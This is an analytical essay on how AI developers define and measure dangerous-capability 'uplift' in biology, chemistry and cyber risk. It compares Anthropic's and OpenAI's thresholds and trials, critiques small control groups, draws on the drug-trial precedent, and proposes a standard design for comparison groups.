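AI developers largely decide for themselves how much a model may help with something dangerous. Their safety policies contain thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Applying a threshold for uplift requires knowing who gets the help, what they could have used instead, and how much better they have to do with the model. Developers usually specify the people and sometimes the alternative, but hardly ever how much improvement counts.

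### What the thresholds leave undefined

The newest wording is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has a similar pair of thresholds, one for novices and one for experts. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* repeats them and explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. Amazon's entry in the table comes from the study by Gupta and colleagues.

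| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with what | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Not stated | Enough to "significantly help" |
| Anthropic, new weapons | A well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | For example, a world with only the best AI models of 2023 | Enough to replace one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
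| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Unlimited use of the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | An expert, or nobody if the model can do the work alone | Not stated | Enough to develop a highly dangerous new threat |
| Amazon | Non-experts | Other publicly available research or tools | "Material" uplift, which in the study meant at least 10 percent of the scale |

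Google DeepMind's first threshold covers people with few resources and a moderate scientific background, according to Ho and Berg (2025) in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight developers for Epoch AI. Ho and Berg also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not published a clear danger threshold for any of their individual biological tests.

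OpenAI says its criteria for choosing which dangers to track are partly based on Meta's policy. One criterion is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that existing tools could not produce it at that scale, at that cost or for that attacker. So an attack that a government could already carry out still counts as new if a model enables a student to do it.

"Significantly" and "meaningful" are the hardest words to apply. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on OpenAI's policy, points out that the High threshold could refer to enabling 0.01 percent of novices or all of them. If a million people have the relevant background, that could mean a hundred new potential attackers or a million. An ordinary trial could detect only the larger effect. If a model enabled one novice in 10,000, researchers would have to give it to about 30,000 novices for a 95 percent chance of seeing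 at least one success.

Developers do put numbers on the severity of harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Its newer document includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. Both documents use the same wording about novices, even though the newer one covers much smaller disasters. This makes "meaningful" even harder to define, because a level of help that seems tolerable for a small attack may not be tolerable for a large one.

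Both companies also have numerical thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. For OpenAI, one sign of a Critical model is that it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. Anthropic's threshold is a doubling of the rate of AI progress, but the company has revised it twice since April and says it has been hard to make measurable.

The policies also cover different weapons. An older version of Anthropic's policy, archived in ETO AGORA as *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's two current weapons thresholds cover only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological threats as a subject for further research and has no threshold of the same kind for them. Gupta and colleagues found material uplift only in the radiological domain, so a developer that tested only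 the domains in Anthropic's current thresholds would have missed it.

OpenAI's thresholds may change soon. Constantin reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting its framework after a model neared the Critical threshold for cyberattacks (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

### The choice of reference year

OpenAI uses a 2021 baseline, from before ChatGPT's release, whereas Anthropic gives 2023, after the release, as an example. Help from a 2023 chatbot therefore counts towards uplift for OpenAI but is part of the baseline in Anthropic's example. Anthropic applies that example only to new weapons and well-resourced teams. It gives no date for ordinary people and known weapons, although its trials have used the internet without AI as the comparison.

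A 2023 AI model has a practical advantage over the 2021 web as a baseline, because a company can store the model and run it again unchanged, but nobody can give participants the web as it was in 2021.

OpenAI sorts models into three tiers, and the lower two compare models with different baselines. The first tier covers models that offer minimal advantage over "publicly available information or search engines", and it gives no date for that comparison. The second covers models that give novices meaningful help compared with the tools of 2021. Since free AI models are now publicly available, a new model could meet both descriptions by adding almost nothing to what people can already download but a great deal to what they had in 2021. The cautious reading is that the higher tier would then apply, but OpenAI doesn't say so.

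### Anthropic's 2025 trials

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025, Anthropic used uplift trials to help decide what safeguards each model needed. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans with a detailed rubric.

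Each group had only 8 to 10 people, according to the Future of Life Institute. The participants were contractors from SepalAI and Mercor, two companies that supply workers for AI projects, and the graders came from the consulting firm Deloitte. Outside grading is a strength because Anthropic's own staff might have wanted a particular result.

Anthropic reported that people with Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as the control group, and people with Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. It had set a ratio of 5 as the sign of significant additional risk. Ho and Berg give the control group's score as 25 percent, from which the other scores follow:

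| Group | Score | Ratio to control | Gain | Reached a ratio of 5? | Gained at least 10 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – | – | – | – |
| Sonnet 4 | about 42.5% | 1.70 | 17.5 points | No | Yes |
| Opus 4 | about 63% | 2.53 | 38 points | No | Yes |

The last column applies the minimum effect that Amazon later used in its own study. Both models would have exceeded it by a wide margin, though Amazon's full rule also required statistical significance and a second comparison. The same scores look like a large effect by one developer's standard but fall well short of another's.

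Anthropic released Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a set of safeguards that includes automatic filters for dangerous biological requests and stronger security against theft of the model. It kept Sonnet 4 at the lower Level 2. But Opus 4 had reached only about half of the fivefold ratio, so that threshold can't have determined which safeguards the models received.

Ho and Berg found the threshold puzzling. The control score was 25 percent, so a fivefold increase would require a score of 125 percent, and Anthropic had not published the range of possible scores. If the maximum was 100 percent, the highest possible ratio was 4, so no model could have reached the threshold.

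Anthropic also gave a figure of 0.8 for "raw uplift" beside the ratio of 5. Ho and Berg suggest that raw uplift might be the gain divided by the assisted group's score. On that definition, a ratio of 5 always gives 0.8, so the second figure adds no information. Another possibility is that Anthropic expected the control group to score 20 percent and set the threshold at a perfect score, which is five times as high and 80 percentage points higher. This is only a guess, but it would explain how a sensible threshold became impossible to reach once the control group did slightly better than expected.

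### How two people can change the ratio

With so few participants, a ratio depends heavily on who happens to be in the control group. Imagine ten control participants who score 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 35, 45 and 55 percent. Their average is 25, as in Anthropic's trial. The table replaces two of them and leaves everyone with a model unchanged:

| Control group | Average | Sonnet 4 ratio | Opus 4 ratio |
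|---|---|---|---|
| The original ten | 25% | 1.70 | 2.53 |
| The two best replaced by people who score 10 | 17% | 2.50 | 3.72 |
| The two worst replaced by people who score 55 | 34.5% | 1.23 | 1.83 |

Two weaker participants in the control group would have raised Sonnet 4's ratio almost to Opus 4's actual ratio, while two stronger ones would have lowered Opus 4's ratio to just above Sonnet 4's actual ratio.

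People with Opus 4 score about 21 points higher than people with Sonnet 4 in every row. If scores varied as much within each group as in this example, the margin of error on that gap would be about 15 points, so the gap was probably not due to chance. Anthropic's evidence that Opus 4 was more helpful than Sonnet 4 was therefore stronger than its evidence about how close either model was to a fivefold ratio.

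### Proving danger or ruling it out

Anthropic explained its decision about Opus 4 as a precaution, writing that it could no longer "confidently rule out" that the model would help people with basic scientific backgrounds develop such weapons. OpenAI reasoned the same way two months later in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), which describes a model that could browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated the model as High in biology and chemistry while acknowledging that it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

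Few results from a small trial will be convincing. A small trial therefore usually favors release without added safeguards, because the developer adds them only when it has proof of danger. It favors caution instead if the developer adds safeguards unless it can rule danger out.

In the example with ten people per group, if the assisted scores varied as much as the control scores, the 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4's ratio would run from about 1.7 to 4.6, which narrowly excludes a fivefold ratio. With eight people per group and the same averages and spread, the interval would run from 1.6 to 5.1, which includes a fivefold ratio. Anthropic's groups had between 8 and 10 people, so the result under a strict rule that required ruling out a fivefold ratio could have depended on one or two recruits.

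Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic uses a strict rule. OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment" from all the evidence, including how reliable each test is. It also treats what a model does in testing as a lower bound on what users may get from it later. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, saying they could miss new risks or raise false alarms. It now says it can't specify beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

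There is a good case for this flexibility, since a developer that followed the fivefold threshold literally would have released Opus 4 without the extra protections. But it would also let a less careful developer dismiss a worrying result, and outsiders would have no earlier commitment to judge that developer by.

Precaution may also weaken the case for running trials. Once a developer has decided to protect every leading model against misuse by novices, another trial with novices will rarely change what the developer does. The remaining question is whether the model helps experts, and answering it requires different participants.

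### How Anthropic's comparisons changed

Anthropic's later tests followed that path. The table lists the main exercises with people from 2024 to 2026.

| Test | Participants | Comparison group | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, laboratory pilot | Eight people doing basic laboratory work | Internet only | Performance on the tasks |
| 2025, Claude 4 models | Contractors in groups of 8 to 10 | Internet only | Score relative to the control group |
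| April 2026, Mythos Preview | Biologists with PhDs | Six people with the internet only, ten with Opus 4.6 | Critical failures, out of 18 |
| June 2026, Mythos 5 | Six teams of a biologist and an AI expert | No team without the model | Experts' ratings and estimates of time saved |
| September 2026, Mythos 5.1 | Five similar teams | No team without the model | Experts' ratings |

The laboratory pilot found no sign of uplift. Anthropic noted that all participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet, and took this as a hint that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many experts believed. However, the tasks were fairly basic, so a ceiling effect could have hidden any uplift. In the much larger trial by Hong and colleagues, only 6.6 percent of the internet group completed the core sequence. The two control groups suggest opposite conclusions about how hard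 laboratory work is for beginners, probably mainly because their tasks differed.

Between the 2025 trials and the one in April 2026, Anthropic changed the participants, the task's scoring and the threshold, so the published results can't be used to work out how much more helpful the models became over that year. Comparing the control groups' scores doesn't help, because one is a percentage on an unpublished rubric and the other is a count of critical failures.

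The fivefold ratio measured uplift by comparing participants who used the model with a control group, whereas the April threshold, an average of fewer than 1.8 critical failures, applies only to the performance of participants who use the model. This avoids the problem that a fivefold improvement is impossible when the control group scores 25 percent. But the result now depends more on the participants' own ability. If a group of exceptional biologists averaged 1.5 failures with only the internet, they would still meet the threshold with a useless model. A group of beginners might stay above 1.8 even with a model that helped them enormously.

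The same result can also sound more alarming when developers report failures rather than failures avoided. In April, biologists with Mythos Preview had 35 percent fewer failures than those with Opus 4.6 (4.3 compared with 6.6), which means they avoided 20 percent more of the 18 possible failures (13.7 compared with 11.4).

Anthropic rewrote its expert threshold in May 2026, a month before the Mythos 5 exercise. A March 2025 version described models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programs of moderately resourced states. The current version covers models that can replace scarce specialists. Anthropic (2026) says the revision was meant to match the danger it has in mind more closely.

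Testing whether a model can replace a specialist requires a different comparison from an ordinary uplift trial. The natural test would compare teams that have the new model but no leading specialist with teams that have a specialist but only the AI available in 2023. If both did equally well, the model would be a substitute for the specialist on that task. Anthropic's June comparison of general microbiologists with specialists in plant disease came close to this test, but the specialists also had Mythos 5.

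Anthropic can skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier. This is reasonable if an earlier trial tested a model at least as capable. It is harder to defend if the new model is weaker overall but better at biology, or easier for novices to use.

### What other developers use instead

OpenAI ran its own trial with GPT-4 in 2024, and Meta ran one with written tasks for Llama 3. Ho and Berg found that, as of mid-2025, only Anthropic claimed to have run such trials with its current models, which matches the Future of Life Institute's survey.

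The pace of model releases partly explains OpenAI's choice of tests. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it was releasing better models more often than before and needed tests that could keep up, along with occasional slower, more thorough studies.

Ho and Berg estimated that automatically graded question sets made up about 40 percent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 percent of OpenAI's and 80 percent of Google DeepMind's. Google DeepMind reported five tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, most of them multiple choice. Meta wrote that it had tested Llama 4 for biological risks but gave almost no details. xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no biological test results.

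OpenAI still relied on tests of this kind in October 2026. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a model for life-science research, lists eight biological and chemical tests, none of which is a trial with a control group. They include answering questions about laboratory procedures, solving virology problems and predicting how proteins behave.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, the company's main model that autumn, was its first to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. That threshold describes what a model can do with the right tools and without a person guiding each step, so a control group of people wouldn't help much in deciding whether a model has reached it. A control group is more useful for biological thresholds for novices, because the person has to do part of the work.

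Developers without a control group usually compare a model's score with experts' scores, which can lead to odd conclusions. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated, meaning too easy to be useful, because Claude had passed the expert baseline. The best model at the time scored 43.8 percent, about twice the experts' 22.1 percent but less than half of the available marks. The test could therefore still measure whether models were improving, even though it could no longer show whether they were better than experts.

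Both companies interpret high scores on these tests with some caution. OpenAI says that a low score can help rule out a dangerous ability, but that a high one doesn't establish it. Ho and Berg agree, and add that laboratory work involves physical skill and equipment that no question set measures. On this view, a high score is a reason to investigate further, and a controlled trial is one way to do so. A developer that skips the trial and applies safeguards at once protects the public but doesn't learn how large the uplift was.

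### How much outsiders can check

Ho and Berg mainly complain that developers publish too little for anyone to interpret their tests. Anthropic did best in their review, with ten biological tests for Opus 4 compared with four for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models. It was also the only developer to give specific danger thresholds. Much of Ho and Berg's criticism is of Anthropic because readers can only question thresholds that a company publishes.

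Developers have a serious reason for withholding some of this material. A rubric for grading attack plans lists the steps that matter and the mistakes that ruin a plan, so it could guide an attacker. Ho and Berg accept this, but they don't think it explains everything that is missing. Publishing the range of possible scores, who conducted the tests, or how hard the testers tried to get the model to perform its best would not help anyone build a weapon. The range alone would have let readers check whether a fivefold ratio was possible.

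These gaps are harder to excuse because safeguards cost money and annoy customers, so a developer may prefer not to look too hard for dangerous abilities. Ho and Berg therefore trust outside testers more, such as government institutes in Britain and the United States. But these testers may not get the newest models before release, and they publish less often. Readers also rarely learn how one company's model does on another company's test. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini was about as capable overall as Opus 4, but nobody knows how people using o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's planning trial.

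Ho and Berg still thought Anthropic was largely right to protect Opus 4. The published tests gave no strong evidence that AI could enable amateurs to build biological weapons, but they made the danger too plausible for the company to dismiss. Ho and Berg expected laboratory trials to reduce the uncertainty without removing it. For example, a trial may exaggerate uplift if it supplies equipment that attackers would struggle to get, and may understate it if it ends too soon.

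Anthropic's current policy partly answers the complaint about secrecy. The company publishes regular risk reports with sensitive parts removed, and it must now disclose when it has removed something. It also asks any outside reviewers of a report to judge whether the removals were justified and whether the removed parts affect any disagreement with the report's conclusions. A reviewer with access to a trial's rubric and individual scores could confirm that the threshold was achievable and that the ratio didn't depend on two unusual control participants, without revealing any of the rubric.

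## What a standard for comparison groups could fix

Developers already have several official and voluntary texts to guide them in testing AI models. Most cover how to report a comparison, but few cover how to choose one. Two studies can therefore disclose everything and still have results that aren't comparable.

In the earlier hypothetical task, a new model gave novices a gain of 30 percentage points over the web but only 10 over an older model. Suppose two developers test equally capable models, and one reports the 30-point gain while the other reports the 10-point gain, each with a full description of its control group. Readers can see why the gains differ, but they can't convert one into the other, because neither developer ran the other's control group.

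### What existing texts require

The text closest to law is the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers the most advanced general-purpose AI models. Companies can follow it to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. They may also show compliance by other means, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026.

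Companies that sign the Code commit to rigorous evaluations, meaning ones that are internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. The Code's examples of internal validity include large enough samples, measures of statistical power, control of confounding variables and blinded graders. A developer with six people in its control group would struggle to meet these standards. But a developer could follow all of the examples whether its control group used only the web or had an older model.

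The Code also covers elicitation, which means getting a model to perform at its best. Testers must match the abilities of the people who might misuse the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A trial whose participants barely know how to use a chatbot would not represent a skilled attacker. This provision affects how the treatment group uses the model but sets no requirements for the control group.

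The Code is more specific about reporting. Developers must give the EU's AI Office a detailed description of their evaluations if it asks for one. They must keep that description for at least ten years after the model goes on the market, but the public gets only a summary.

*Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, comes closer to a rule for choosing comparison groups. It recommends that before training a model, developers identify the attackers who might misuse it and the chain of tasks those attackers would have to complete. Developers should then judge the model's risk relative to the tools attackers already have, including existing models. This baseline changes as new tools become available, unlike OpenAI's fixed comparison with the tools of 2021. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation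 Models* makes clear that the practices are voluntary.

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, each with a minimum and a full version. It covers only the quality of reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks. A developer that uses a human baseline must report how long people had and what resources they could use. For full marks, it must also describe their incentives and how long they actually spent. A developer without a human baseline must explain why and offer another reference point. McCaslin and colleagues warn that using other models as the reference point carries the "boiling frog" risk described earlier.

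These criteria apply to tests of a model on its own. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues offer provisional advice based on interviews with people who have run such studies. They advise researchers to report how they defined a novice, how they recruited participants, what the trial was too small to show and what they did to prevent contamination. Researchers should also report participants' experience with AI and any training they received.

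Some of the advice concerns design. Participants should be about as motivated as an attacker, which may require hourly pay plus bonuses for reaching milestones. Most interviewees also thought that safety trials should use people who already know AI tools or are trained to use them. But McCaslin and colleagues see no obvious best choice of task and no simple way to define the control group, so they mostly recommend disclosure. Disclosure can still improve design, since a developer that has to defend a six-person control group may recruit a larger one.

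### The precedent of drug trials

Medicine has had rules on choosing a control group for much longer. In 2000, the ICH, an international body of drug regulators and manufacturers, adopted a guideline on the subject called E10. It describes five kinds of control, each of which has a rough equivalent in uplift research:

| Control in a drug trial | Nearest equivalent in an uplift study |
|---|---|
| A placebo | The same interface with the AI switched off |
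| No treatment | The web without AI |
| A different dose of the same drug | Fewer hours with the model, or a weaker version of it |
| Another active drug | An older model or an openly available one |
| Patients outside the trial | An earlier trial's control group |

Under E10, the right control for a trial depends on what the trial has to show, which treatments already exist and what is ethical. A company has to justify its choice to regulators, who can refuse to approve the drug.

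If a new drug does no better than an existing one, both may have worked, or neither may have worked and the trial could not detect a benefit. E10 calls a trial's ability to tell an effective treatment from an ineffective one "assay sensitivity". A trial can demonstrate it by including both a placebo group and a group taking the existing drug. Similarly, if people do equally well with a new AI model and an old one, a web-only group can show whether either model helped.

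E10 also covers unfair comparisons, such as giving the rival drug at too low a dose or recruiting patients who have already failed to respond to it. *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres et al., 2006) reviewed 42 reports of trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other, 33 of which had company sponsors. In 90 percent of the sponsored comparisons it assessed, the overall result favored the sponsor's drug. The possible causes it identified included the choice of doses, the rules on who could take part, the statistics and the wording of the findings.

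The painkiller Vioxx shows how a trial with a single comparator can leave it unclear whether a drug is dangerous. In a large trial published in 2000, its maker, Merck, compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller. Several times as many people had heart attacks on Vioxx as on naproxen. Merck suggested that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial had no placebo group to test this. A later placebo-controlled trial found that Vioxx itself raised the risk, and Merck withdrew it in 2004. McCaslin and colleagues cite the case as a warning to the AI industry, because Merck purposely obscured worrying data about the drug for years.

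### Where the analogy fails

A drug company usually wants to find a large benefit, so it gains from a weak comparator, whereas an AI developer testing for dangerous uplift gains from a strong comparator because it would rather find a small effect. In the example at the start of this section, a drug company would choose the comparison with the web, and an AI developer would choose the comparison with the older model.

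Rules copied from medicine could therefore guard against the wrong bias. Requiring a comparison with the best existing treatment makes it harder for a drug company to exaggerate. The same requirement would give an AI developer the comparison that makes its model look safest. (Productivity trials are more like drug trials, because a company selling a coding assistant wants to find a large gain.)

A weak trial also has different consequences for a drug company and an AI developer. A drug normally stays off the market until trials show that it works, so a company that runs a trial too small to detect a benefit mostly hurts itself. A developer that runs a trial too small to detect dangerous uplift may be able to release its model sooner. An uplift trial is more like a trial that looks for a drug's side effects, which the company would also prefer not to find.

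Uplift studies also differ from drug trials in practical ways. Researchers can't recruit attackers the way they recruit patients with a disease. Anyone can tell whether a chatbot is answering, whereas a patient often can't tell a drug from a placebo. The web and the AI models that people use for free also change substantially over ten years, while an older drug works much as it did.

### Proposals for uplift studies

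The practitioners who spoke to Paskov and colleagues wanted clearer conventions for uplift research. They suggested that researchers identify the technology or way of working that the model would replace, and choose a control group that fits the decision the trial will inform. Where possible, each field, such as academic research or professional services, would have its own standard package of controls and reference points.

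Paskov and colleagues present these ideas as possible remedies and don't specify what any package should contain. Only one of the 16 people they interviewed worked for an AI company, so the proposals are weak evidence of what developers would accept.

The 33 guidelines by Kelly and colleagues are more detailed. Under them, researchers should define their population by expertise and AI literacy, state who is eligible and name one main outcome in advance. They should also justify the control condition, which could be no tool, an inactive copy of the interface, another tool or normal practice. Most of the guidelines are still about explaining a choice, so two researchers could follow all 33 and use different control groups.

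For new claims about AI's effects, Kelly and colleagues want a P value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05, because early false positives could mislead a young field. In safety research, the stricter threshold makes real effects easier to miss. With 40 people per group and true success rates of 10 and 40 percent, it cuts the chance of detecting the effect from 89 to 62 percent. However, they allow a looser threshold for direct replications, which could include repeats of a standard trial.

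They also acknowledge that nobody has yet shown that following the guidelines improves research, and that small teams may find them hard to afford.

Other researchers have developed parts of a standard. Gupta and colleagues set eligibility limits and a threshold for material uplift before Amazon's trial, and Wei and colleagues' checklist covers human baselines. A standard for comparison groups would have to settle all these choices together.

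### A specimen specification

The example below is for molecular cloning, the harmless DNA-assembly task from the 2025 laboratory trial. It assumes that the equipment, time limit and test for success are already fixed. There is one treatment group, which has the web and the new model without its safeguards, and there are two control groups. The numbers are illustrative.

| Clause | Specification | Choice it removes | Choice that remains |
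|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | At least one college biology course, no biology degree, and no more than two weeks of hands-on laboratory work | Counting graduates or complete beginners as novices | Whom to invite within these limits |
| First control group | Today's web, with chatbots and AI search summaries blocked | Supplying only textbooks, or leaving AI summaries on | How strictly to enforce the block |
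| Second control group | The same web plus the best open-weight model, without safeguards, from a list published each January | Picking a convenient older model | Who writes the list, and how they define "best" |
| Recruitment and pay | An outside organization recruits at three or more sites. Everyone gets the same hourly wage, plus 40 hours' pay for success | Using the developer's staff, or rewarding attendance alone | Which sites to use |
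| Training | Everyone takes the same four-hour AI course before random assignment. Half of each group already use AI weekly | Training only one group, or recruiting mostly unskilled users | How good the course is |
| Minimum sample | 130 people in each group | Running a very small trial | Whether to recruit more |
| Effect measure | The difference in success rates from each control group, with 95 percent confidence intervals, counting everyone assigned | Switching to a more flattering measure, or dropping people afterwards | How large a gain is too large |
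| Human reference | The average success rate of 20 professionals with at least two years' experience of cloning, using the first control group's tools and time limit | Comparing novices with only the best or worst experts | What the comparison implies for safety |

The eligibility clause narrows the meaning of "novice," but novices can still differ in how much biology they know. A history student who took one biology course and a biology student a month from graduating could both qualify, so it still matters which sites a study recruits from.

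The training clause deals with AI literacy through a course and a fixed mix of users. The course should teach simple techniques that people often miss, such as uploading photographs of an experiment. The fixed mix prevents a developer from lowering the result by recruiting people who are bad at using AI. In the earlier example of skilled and unskilled users, every trial would show an uplift of 20 points.

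The human reference shows how far novices are from professional performance, and whether the task is feasible in the time allowed. It is only a rough guide, since the margin of error would be about 18 points if 80 percent of the 20 professionals succeeded. But organizers could afford to recruit more professionals, because they could reuse the measurement until the task changed.

### Why 130 people per group

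The minimum sample comes from deciding that the trial should have a 90 percent chance of detecting a gain of 20 percentage points. If the true success rates are *C* without the model and *T* with it, and *m* is their average, the number needed in each group is roughly:

n = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 1.28 × √(*C*(1 − *C*) + *T*(1 − *T*))]² / (*T* − *C*)²

| Success rate without the model | Success rate with it | People needed per group |
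|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25% | 65 |
| 20% | 40% | 109 |
| 40% | 60% | 130 |

The last row is the worst case, because results vary most when success rates are near one half. With 130 people per group, the trial can detect a 20-point gain whatever the control group's success rate. This would avoid the main problem with the 2025 trial, whose researchers planned around a success rate that proved far too high. The guarantee applies only to differences in percentage points, so a trial of this size would probably miss a rise from 1 to 5 percent, even though that is a fivefold increase.

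A standard also needs a rule for interpreting results. Under the specimen standard, a developer could claim to have ruled out a large gain over a control group only if the whole confidence interval for that comparison was below 20 points. A statistically nonsignificant difference would not be enough.

Under this rule, the 2025 trial's results for cloning and cell culture differ, although neither was statistically significant. The interval for the effect of AI on cloning reached a gain of about 9 points, so the trial ruled out a gain of 20. It did not rule out a gain of 20 for cell culture, where the interval reached about 29 points.

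The 20-point line is a judgment about safety that no statistical method can supply. A stricter line would require many more participants. A study would need about 525 people per group to detect a 10-point gain at any control-group success rate.

### Reporting both comparisons

Suppose 20 percent of people succeed with the web, 35 percent with the open-weight model and 45 percent with the new model. The specimen would require the developer to publish both gains:

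| Comparison | Gain | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New model against the web | 25 points | 14 to 36 |
| New model against the open-weight model | 10 points | −2 to 22 |

A developer free to choose could report only the second row and describe the gain as not statistically significant. With both rows, readers can see that AI has made the task much easier, that the new model's own contribution is uncertain, and that the trial has not ruled out a 20-point gain over what anyone can download.

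Publishing two results lets a company quote only the smaller one in its announcement. A standard could reduce this selective quotation by stating beforehand which comparison informs which decision.

### Keeping the conditions current

Any fixed specification will go out of date, probably starting with the second control group. Suppose the best open-weight model lets 25 percent of novices succeed in January, and a better one lets 35 percent succeed by December. If the standard still specifies the January model, a new model with a 40 percent success rate will appear to add 15 percentage points, though it adds only 5 over what people can download in December.

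Revising the list on a fixed date would limit this error and stop developers from requesting a new comparator whenever it suited them. A developer could still schedule its trial for just after a revision, when the comparator is strongest, but that would shrink only one of the two results, since the web-only comparison doesn't depend on the list.

Researchers can store an open-weight model and run the same copy throughout a trial, but keeping a closed model unchanged is harder. The practitioners Paskov and colleagues interviewed suggested that companies guarantee access to a fixed version for the length of a study, which would also keep the treatment group's model from changing partway through.

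Some institution would have to be responsible for the timetable. People who drafted the EU Code's safety chapter urged the AI Office, in a statement included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, to keep supplementing the Code with guidance as circumstances change. That guidance could include an annual list of comparison models. The thresholds would also need revision, as Gupta and colleagues expect Amazon's will.

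### One population and many threats

A standard trial of novices doesn't measure how much AI would help trained chemists or government laboratories. NIST notes that a criminal organization and a state might use the same ability in different ways, so developers may need a separate threat profile for each.

Standardization could make this problem worse. If developers now test different people on different tasks, their results are hard to compare, but together they test for more dangers. If every developer adopted the cloning trial, they would all overlook the same dangers. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route to harm doesn't rule out uplift on routes the study didn't test.

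The specification would work best as a minimum. Developers could still run other trials, and those with reason to worry about experts would still have to test experts. A second specification could cover trained people, with its own eligibility limits and a harder task. Organizers should report the two groups separately and could run the expert version less often.

Even then, a standard would mainly improve comparisons between developers. It can't show that students cloning harmless DNA are a good model of an attacker. Paskov and colleagues conclude that policy should rest on several studies with different designs, and a common trial would be only one of them.

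### Time and money

The 2025 trial cost $1.9 million for 153 people, or about $12,400 each. At that rate, the specimen's three groups would cost about $4.8 million, although a trial of a single task might be cheaper. Such a trial would also take months, and most developers would not want to delay a release that long.

Sharing control groups would reduce the cost considerably. Suppose five developers each want to test a model:

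| Arrangement | Participants | Cost per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Five separate trials, each with two control groups | 1,950 | $4.8 million |
| One trial with five treatment groups and two shared control groups | 910 | $2.3 million |

Sharing a control group would also let readers compare the five models directly, since participants would all come from the same pool and do the same task. This design has worked in medicine, where Britain's RECOVERY trial compared several COVID-19 treatments with a shared group of patients who received usual care.

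The weakness of this arrangement is that all five results depend on the same control participants. If the web-only group happens to score 5 points too low, all five models will look 5 points more helpful than they are. The models' ranking wouldn't change, but several could appear to cross a threshold together. Organizers could spend some of the savings on larger control groups to make such errors smaller.

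Developers would also have to coordinate, because they release models at different times. Comparing this year's users with last year's control group would lose the benefit of random assignment. Organizers could run a shared trial on a regular schedule or recruit control participants continuously. Either would need steady funding. Paskov and colleagues think public and philanthropic funders are best placed to support work that no single organization has an incentive to do.

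A shared standard would not make trials fast enough to run before every release. Trials could more realistically be used to calibrate quicker tests. If several shared trials showed that models above a certain score on an automated test also gave novices a large gain in the laboratory, developers could act on the score without waiting for the next trial. They would have to keep checking this relationship, because it might not hold for new kinds of model.

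### Sensitive details

Some information about dangerous tasks, such as grading rubrics, should stay private, but hardly any of it concerns the comparison group. The proposals differ on how much to share. Kelly and colleagues ask researchers to publish instructions, rubrics, AI prompts and participants' anonymized data. This level of sharing suits a study of office work better than a study of attack planning. They also suggest giving the control group access to the AI after the study, for fairness, but this would be unwise if the model has no safeguards.

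For dangerous tasks, McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving sensitive details out of the public report and giving them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute. The developer would print a statement from that body in its report. The EU Code similarly separates the full description available to the AI Office from the public summary. A standard could list the details that must always be public, starting with the number of people in each group, what each group could use and both success rates.

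The success rates could be sensitive if attackers learned from them that a model was worth trying. For a harmless task like cloning, this risk seems small, and hiding the rates would defeat much of the purpose of the trial.

### Discretion in grading and recruitment

Even if a standard fixes the comparison groups, a developer that wants a low result can still try to influence other choices. Heres and colleagues found possible sources of bias throughout the antipsychotic trials, from the doses to the wording, so one rule is unlikely to remove them all.

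Grading offers the most room. Suppose graders score written plans out of 100, with averages of 50 for the control group and 60 for people with the model, and a standard deviation of 20 in both groups. The measured gain then depends on the pass mark:

| Pass mark | Control group passing | Treatment group passing | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| 90 | 2% | 7% | 4 points |

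A developer could turn a large measured gain into a small one by counting only near-perfect plans as successes, even if the participants, their tools and their work stayed the same. The developer could reasonably say that only near-perfect plans are dangerous.

The specimen avoids most of this problem because a laboratory test can show whether someone has assembled the right DNA. Written tasks need more safeguards, so organizers should fix the pass mark before anyone starts and publish average scores as well as pass rates. Kelly and colleagues also recommend using graders who have no other role in the study and don't know which group produced the work. They suggest requiring a reliability score of at least 0.70, where 1 means graders agree perfectly.

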